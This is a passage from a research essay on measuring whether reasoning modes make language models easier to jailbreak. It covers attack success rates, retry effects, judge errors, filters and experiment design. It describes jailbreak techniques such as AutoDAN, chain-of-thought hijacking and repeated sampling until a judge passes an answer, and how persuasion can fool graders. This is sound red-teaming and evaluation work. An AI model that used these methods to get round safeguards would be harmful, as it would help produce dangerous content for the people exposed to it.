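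Young, who also compared a separately trained pair (Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking), offers another explanation for such conflicts. Young suggests that studies using attacks designed for reasoning models often find that reasoning makes models less safe, while studies using general attacks often find that it makes them safer. That doesn't fit Yang's experiment, in which general attacks usually worked better with thinking on.

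### How a new release can reverse the result

The FlagEval results show how much a model's later training can matter. Alibaba updated Qwen3-235B in July 2025 and split it into separate instruct and thinking models. The table gives the success rates of the same 96 jailbreak prompts.

| Qwen3-235B | Without thinking (%) | With thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| July 2025 release | 12.5 | 17.7 |

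Within each release, the success rate was 5 to 7 points higher with thinking, a difference that could easily be chance. Between the original release and the July update, the rate fell by 44 points without thinking and 46 points with it. Comparing models from different releases would therefore mostly measure the effect of the update. Thinking would appear to raise the success rate from 12.5% to 63.5% if the July instruct model were compared with the original model in thinking mode, and to lower it from 56.2% to 17.7% if the original model without thinking were compared with the July thinking model.

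Newer training could also account for much or all of the advantage that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has over V3. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time against the March 2025 version of V3 and 39.6% of the time against the May 2025 version of R1. But the later DeepSeek-V3.1 was about as resistant as R1 even with thinking off, with a success rate of 34.4%.

Developers' ordinary training choices can skew the comparison in either direction. If a company trains its reasoning model last, it may include newly published jailbreaks and more examples of refusal, so reasoning appears to make the model safer. Fine-tuning a chat model with good safety training only on mathematics and code may instead erase some of its refusals and make reasoning look dangerous. Even a small amount of data can matter, since Yong and Bach removed most of this damage with 50 examples of safety reasoning.

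*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.3 with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The reasoning version gave in to jailbreak prompts less often than the original (74.6% compared with 82.1%), but it also gave fewer safe responses to a broad set of plain harmful requests (46.0% compared with 52.9%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 did better than V3 on both measures.

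The choice of attack can change which model appears more vulnerable, even when the models stay the same. Yang tested the same March version of V3 and May version of R1 as the FlagEval team and got the opposite result on AdvBench, where AutoDAN succeeded 38.3% of the time on V3 and 70.8% on R1. On HarmBench the two were almost level, at 70.0% and 72.5%. To save computation, Yang reused prompts that had already worked on the open models, and DeepSeek had made some of those models by fine-tuning on R1's outputs. Prompts that defeat those models may transfer especially well to R1, so reusing them could have made V3 look safer by comparison.

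## How baselines, attacks and scoring distort the comparison

Comparing one model with thinking on and off removes most other differences, but the comparison can still mislead. One mode may comply more with requests of every kind, the attacker may have prepared better for one mode, or the judge may make more mistakes on one mode's answers. Any of these can make attack success rates differ even when both modes are equally easy to persuade.

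### The difference in lift

Suppose a model gives the following results, in percent.

| Mode | Matched control | Persuasive prompt | Lift (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 10 | 30 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Thinking off | 5 | 25 | 20 | 6.3 |

The attack success rate is higher with thinking on, at 30% compared with 25%. But the same gap of 5 points is already there in the controls, so it reflects a greater willingness to comply and not a greater openness to persuasion. The quantity that answers the question is the difference in lift:

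(persuasive − control, thinking on) − (persuasive − control, thinking off)

In this example, persuasion raises compliance by 20 percentage points whether thinking is on or off, so the difference is zero. But persuasion multiplies the odds of compliance by 3.9 with thinking on and by 6.3 with it off, so the same four percentages give a third answer on the odds scale, where the model looks easier to persuade when it doesn't think.

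Both scales are legitimate. Percentage points count the extra harmful answers per hundred requests, which matters most to anyone worried about harm. Odds better measure how strongly the text influences the model, because even a strong influence changes few answers when the model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies. The next table applies an odds ratio of 4 to different starting rates of harmful answers.

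| Compliance with control (%) | Compliance with persuasion (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 30.8 | 20.8 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| 90 | 97.3 | 7.3 |
| 99 | 99.7 | 0.7 |

If thinking lowered compliance with the controls from 10% to 1% but left the odds ratio unchanged, the lift would fall from about 21 points to 3, and readers could easily mistake that drop for resistance to persuasion. The odds ratio is unstable when rates are near zero, because a single extra success can double it. Studies should therefore publish all four rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

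Jailbreaks rarely succeed on many current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attacks succeed 1.4% of the time, the lift can't exceed 1.4 points, whether thinking is on or off. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing requests that the model sometimes refuses, as Meincke and colleagues did, but they need to pilot the requests in both modes, because a request that is borderline with thinking on may almost always be refused with thinking off.

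### Willingness to comply with anything

A model has a lift of zero if it refuses every request or grants every request. A study therefore also needs requests the model should grant, to distinguish resistance to harmful requests from a tendency to refuse too much. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of national-security and public-safety tests, pairs each harmful prompt with a benign version. Its two scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better on both.

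| Model | Average risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

The two columns rank the models in exactly opposite orders. DeepSeek-R1 has a high risk score and refuses almost no benign prompts, so much of that score may reflect a general willingness to answer. But caution doesn't fully explain the differences in risk, since o1 scored only slightly higher on risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about a quarter as many needless refusals. The last three models in the table are all reasoning models, and they differ enormously on both scores.

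### Unequal numbers of tries

Published comparisons often don't account for differences in the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses per request, and the 31% from a single response.

They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random). At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, reached 88%. The judges differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition alone evidently accounts for much of the success rate. A matched control must get as many tries as the persuasive prompt. If the control gets one try and the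 persuasive prompt gets forty, part of the measured lift comes from the extra tries.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of attempts allowed can change the ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request repeatedly beat one based on a fictional scenario by 32 points. When both could produce at most five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

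Even giving both modes the same number of tries can favour one of them. Suppose that with thinking off a model always grants the same 10 of 100 requests and refuses the rest, while with thinking on it has a 10% chance of granting any request on each try. On a single try, both modes comply 10% of the time. After 20 tries, the share of requests granted at least once is still 10% with thinking off but 88% with thinking on. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect with temperature. Raising it left the single-response success rate at about 20% over most of the range but steadily increased the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded.

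Thinking could have such an effect because the model samples a new chain of thought for each answer, and its decision partly depends on that chain. Some researchers instead count a prompt as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that success rates can drop sharply as the required number of runs rises from one to ten. In the invented example, requiring ten successes out of ten would keep the success rate at 10% with thinking off but reduce it to practically zero with thinking on. The single-attempt rate is the safest main measure because it doesn't depend on how the successes are spread across requests.

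### Tuned attacks and strong attackers

An attacker who develops prompts against one mode will tend to find that mode weaker, even if both are equally vulnerable. Imagine 100 prompts that each have a 20% chance of working in either mode. The attacker tries each once with thinking on and keeps the 20 or so that succeed. About four of those 20 will work when tried once with thinking off. The attacker might then report success rates of 100% and 20%, though selection alone produced the gap. Running the chosen prompts again in both modes would remove the gap.

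Fresh runs don't remove the bias when prompts really have been tuned to one mode. Meincke and colleagues made their prompts subtler because reasoning models were detecting the tactics, so those prompts may be better suited to models that think. Running them with thinking off would test a mode they weren't refined for. A fair study would refine prompts against each mode with equal effort, then try every prompt on both.

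The attacker's ability also matters. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used reasoning models as attackers in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. Depending on the attacking model, between 12.9% and 90% of the 70 requests drew a maximally harmful answer from at least one target. Chain-of-thought hijacking, an attack that surrounds a request with a great deal of harmless reasoning, works by distracting the model with length, so even a high success rate is not evidence of persuasion.

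Attacks can also be equalised by how much money they cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not jailbroken. Cost is a sensible measure of practical security, but it would bias a comparison of thinking modes. A model that thinks usually produces more text per reply, so the same money buys the attacker fewer attempts.

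### What the judge reads

With thinking on, a model produces both a chain of thought and an answer. A judge that reads both, as Yang's apparently did, may count harmful reasoning followed by a refusal as a jailbreak. This mistake can't happen when there is no chain of thought. A keyword judge errs the other way, counting compliant answers as refusals because the reasoning before them often contains refusal phrases.

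Trained judges also do worse on reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer to test 18 models built to detect unsafe content. Fourteen scored highest on prompts, lower on answers and lowest on reasoning. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the judge flags. The best judge scored only about 2 points lower on reasoning than on answers (84.3 against 86.1), but WildGuard, a widely used judge, scored about 10 points lower (59.6 against 69.9). The reference labels came mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

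When the question is what the user receives, the judge should see only the final answer. Harmful reasoning may deserve its own measurement, particularly where users can read it, but including it in the attack success rate can raise the rate only for the mode that produces reasoning.

### Partial answers

The choice of whether to count partial answers as successful attacks can reverse a comparison. Suppose that with thinking on, a model gives full harmful help 10% of the time and partial help 30% of the time. With thinking off, it gives full help 20% of the time and partial help 10%. If partial answers count, the attack success rate is 40% with thinking on and 30% with it off, so thinking appears to make the model less safe. If only full help counts, the rates are 10% and 20%, and thinking appears to make it safer.

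Researchers have no settled rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Mu's comparison of six judges counted answers that people had labelled "partially successful" as successes, so the high agreement of the best judges holds for that definition. Nguyen and colleagues ran three scoring procedures on responses to persuasive prompts and got success rates of 62.0% with keyword matching, 52.7% with a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria, and 6.7% with a trained classifier. The procedures also differed in how they chose among several responses, so differences in judging may not explain the whole gap.

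*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much less accurate judging than Mu does. An automatic judge had flagged 6,642 responses from four open models as harmful. People then rated these responses on a five-point scale, where partial compliance or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22% (its text mistakenly attaches the 22% to the harmless responses). On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

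This study's results differ from Mu's partly because one judge had already flagged every response in it as harmful, rightly or wrongly, which removed the easy refusals. One of the attacks also tried each request up to 10,000 times, and that many attempts will turn up a judge's mistakes as well as a model's. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives harmful help still has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. In the paper's main example, correcting for these errors moved the attack with the most attempts from most successful to least successful.

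### How judge errors change the lift

Controls remove some judging errors but not all of them. Let *h* be the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, and *a* the true compliance rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

h × a + f × (1 − a)

If *h* and *f* are the same for the persuasive prompt and its control, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

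measured lift = (h − f) × true lift

So a constant error rate shrinks a real lift but can't create one where there is none. In the opening example, the true lift is 20 points in both modes. A judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on answers written without thinking would measure a lift of 16 points. If the same judge had h = 0.8 and f = 0.2 on answers written after thinking, it would measure 12. Thinking would then appear to reduce the lift by 4 points, only because the judge was less accurate on the answers written after thinking.

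The judge's error rate may also differ between a persuasive prompt and its control, since persuasion can affect the judge too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added flattery, appeals to authority and five other persuasion techniques to incorrect mathematics solutions, then asked 14 language models to grade them. Persuasive wording raised the scores by up to 8% on average. GPT-4o was the most robust, but it still gave scores up to 4.2% higher, and larger models were not much more resistant.

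Those messages were aimed at the grader, while a persuasion jailbreak is aimed at the model under test, so the effect on jailbreak scoring could be smaller. Its direction is also hard to predict. A judge told that the user is a licensed professional might rate the answer acceptable and miss a successful jailbreak. The judge should see the plain harmful request and the answer, without the user's reasons. If the answer repeats those reasons, the experimenters should remove them.

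### Risk and severity

The chance that a model gives harmful help and the damage that help could do are separate quantities:

expected harm = chance of harmful help × average severity when it occurs

If thinking lowered the chance of a harmful answer from 30% to 20% but doubled the average severity from 2 to 4, expected harm would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. This is plausible because a model that plans its answer may write better instructions whether or not it is easier to persuade.

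An average StrongREJECT score combines how often a model answers with how specific and convincing its answers are. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores (s + c − 2) / 8, where *s* is specificity and *c* is convincingness, each rated from 1 to 5. An average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of responses got the top score of 1 and the rest were refusals, or that 60% scored 0.5 and the rest were refusals.

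Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, tried to measure risk and severity separately. They compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts (o1 with GPT-4o, QwQ with Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3) under four jailbreaks. The reasoning model answered less often in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although several gaps were under 3 points. Separate training of the paired models could also explain these gaps.

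To compare severity, judges saw one answer from each model and chose the more harmful and specific one. The table shows the reasoning model's wins divided by its losses, with each draw counted as half a win and half a loss. A value above 1 means the reasoning model's answers seemed worse to the judges.

| Pair | Three language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| o1, GPT-4o | 1.12 to 1.46 | 1.73 |
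| QwQ, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.77 to 1.11 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.01 to 1.67 | not tested |

Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes answers more harmful by adding detail. The o1 result supports this, but the other results are close to even, and people judged only 150 pairs of answers. When GPT-4 rated answers to the same jailbreak from 1 to 5, the reasoning model's average was lower in every pair of models. The pairwise comparison also doesn't measure severity alone, because the compared answers include partial refusals. The paper also tested ordinary models that were asked to reason step by step, which would have been a cleaner comparison, but its caption and main text interpret those results in opposite directions.

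Comparing severity only among harmful answers can also mislead. If thinking helps a model refuse the most obviously harmful requests, the requests it still grants will differ from those it grants without thinking, and the answers might be more or less dangerous for that reason. Severity is easiest to compare on requests that the model granted both with and without thinking.

### Refusals by the model and by the provider's filters

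Companies often place filters around a model. These are separate classifiers that can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. In a test through the company's own service, a blocked request and a refused one can both look like successful defence, but only the refusal is evidence of how the model responded to a persuasive message.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index that compares closed and open models under different conditions. The firm tests closed models through their developers' services, where filters may be active, and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This imitates what a motivated attacker would face in each case, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But if a closed reasoning model scores better than an open non-reasoning one, the cause could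 be its filters, its training or its reasoning, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. It focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes scoring clearer but leaves out most of the cases where an honest claim of permission could change the right answer. Persuasion is hardest to resist in those cases.

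Filters can shrink the observed lift or create a false one. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful answers from the model in the opening example. With thinking on, observed compliance would rise from 2% to 6% instead of from 10% to 30%, so the lift would fall from 20 points to 4 with no change in the model. Now suppose a filter triggered by alarming wording blocks the plain request but not its longer, politer persuasive version. If the model would have granted both, the filter alone makes persuasion appear to work. A study of deliberation should run without filters or record every block separately.

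### A better experiment

A study that avoided these problems would use several models whose thinking can be switched on and off, with the same weights, sampling settings and instructions in both modes. It would cross social cues with sound and unsound arguments. For example, the six versions of a request to look for weaknesses in a company's network could contain the following.

| | No argument | Sound argument | Unsound argument |
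|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Neutral background (the matched control) | A trusted record that the company ordered this test | A claim that looking for weaknesses can't hurt anybody |
| Social cue | Praise for the model's skill | The same record, with praise | The same claim, with praise |

All six would have the same length and tone. The record must come from a source the model has good reason to trust, such as the operator's standing instructions, because otherwise the model can't tell a sound argument from a lie. Complying would then be correct, and the study would not count it as a jailbreak.

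The unsound claim is again the clearest test of whether thinking protects the model. A model that weighs reasons well should still respond to the record, so the record helps distinguish protection from rigidity. If compliance rises equally in all six versions, the model has only become more willing to comply overall. A separate set of ordinary, legitimate requests would show whether either mode refuses too much.

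Each version would get the same number of independent attempts in each mode. If the experimenters refine any prompts, they should spend equal effort on both modes and discard those runs before the final test. Judges would see the plain request and the final answer, but not the chain of thought, the user's reasons or the mode. They would score separately whether the model helped and how dangerous the help was. People would check a random sample from every version and mode, including answers the automatic judge called harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked only flagged answers, so it can't show how many harmful ones its first judge missed.

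The remaining question is how many answers the study needs. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 25% with thinking off, and 10% and 35% with thinking on, so that the lifts are 20 and 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers in each of the four cells must be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [the sum of p(1 − p) over the four rates] / 0.05²

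The sum is 0.0475 + 0.1875 + 0.09 + 0.2275 = 0.5525, so a study needs about 1,730 answers per cell, or 6,900 in total. If all four rates are near 50%, it needs about 3,100 per cell. The most dramatic results from Krishna and colleagues came from 27 outputs per model. With 27 per cell, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more.

The calculation treats every answer as independent, but thinking may change the lift a lot for one request and hardly at all for another. If that difference has a standard deviation of τ across requests, and the model answers each request *m* times per cell, the number of requests needed is about

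(1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + 0.5525 / m) / 0.05²

With τ at 15 points and ten answers per cell, that is 244 requests. With only six requests, the standard error would stay above 6 points however many answers the experimenters collected for each one. Running 244 requests in all six versions and both modes, ten times each, would take 29,280 answers per model.
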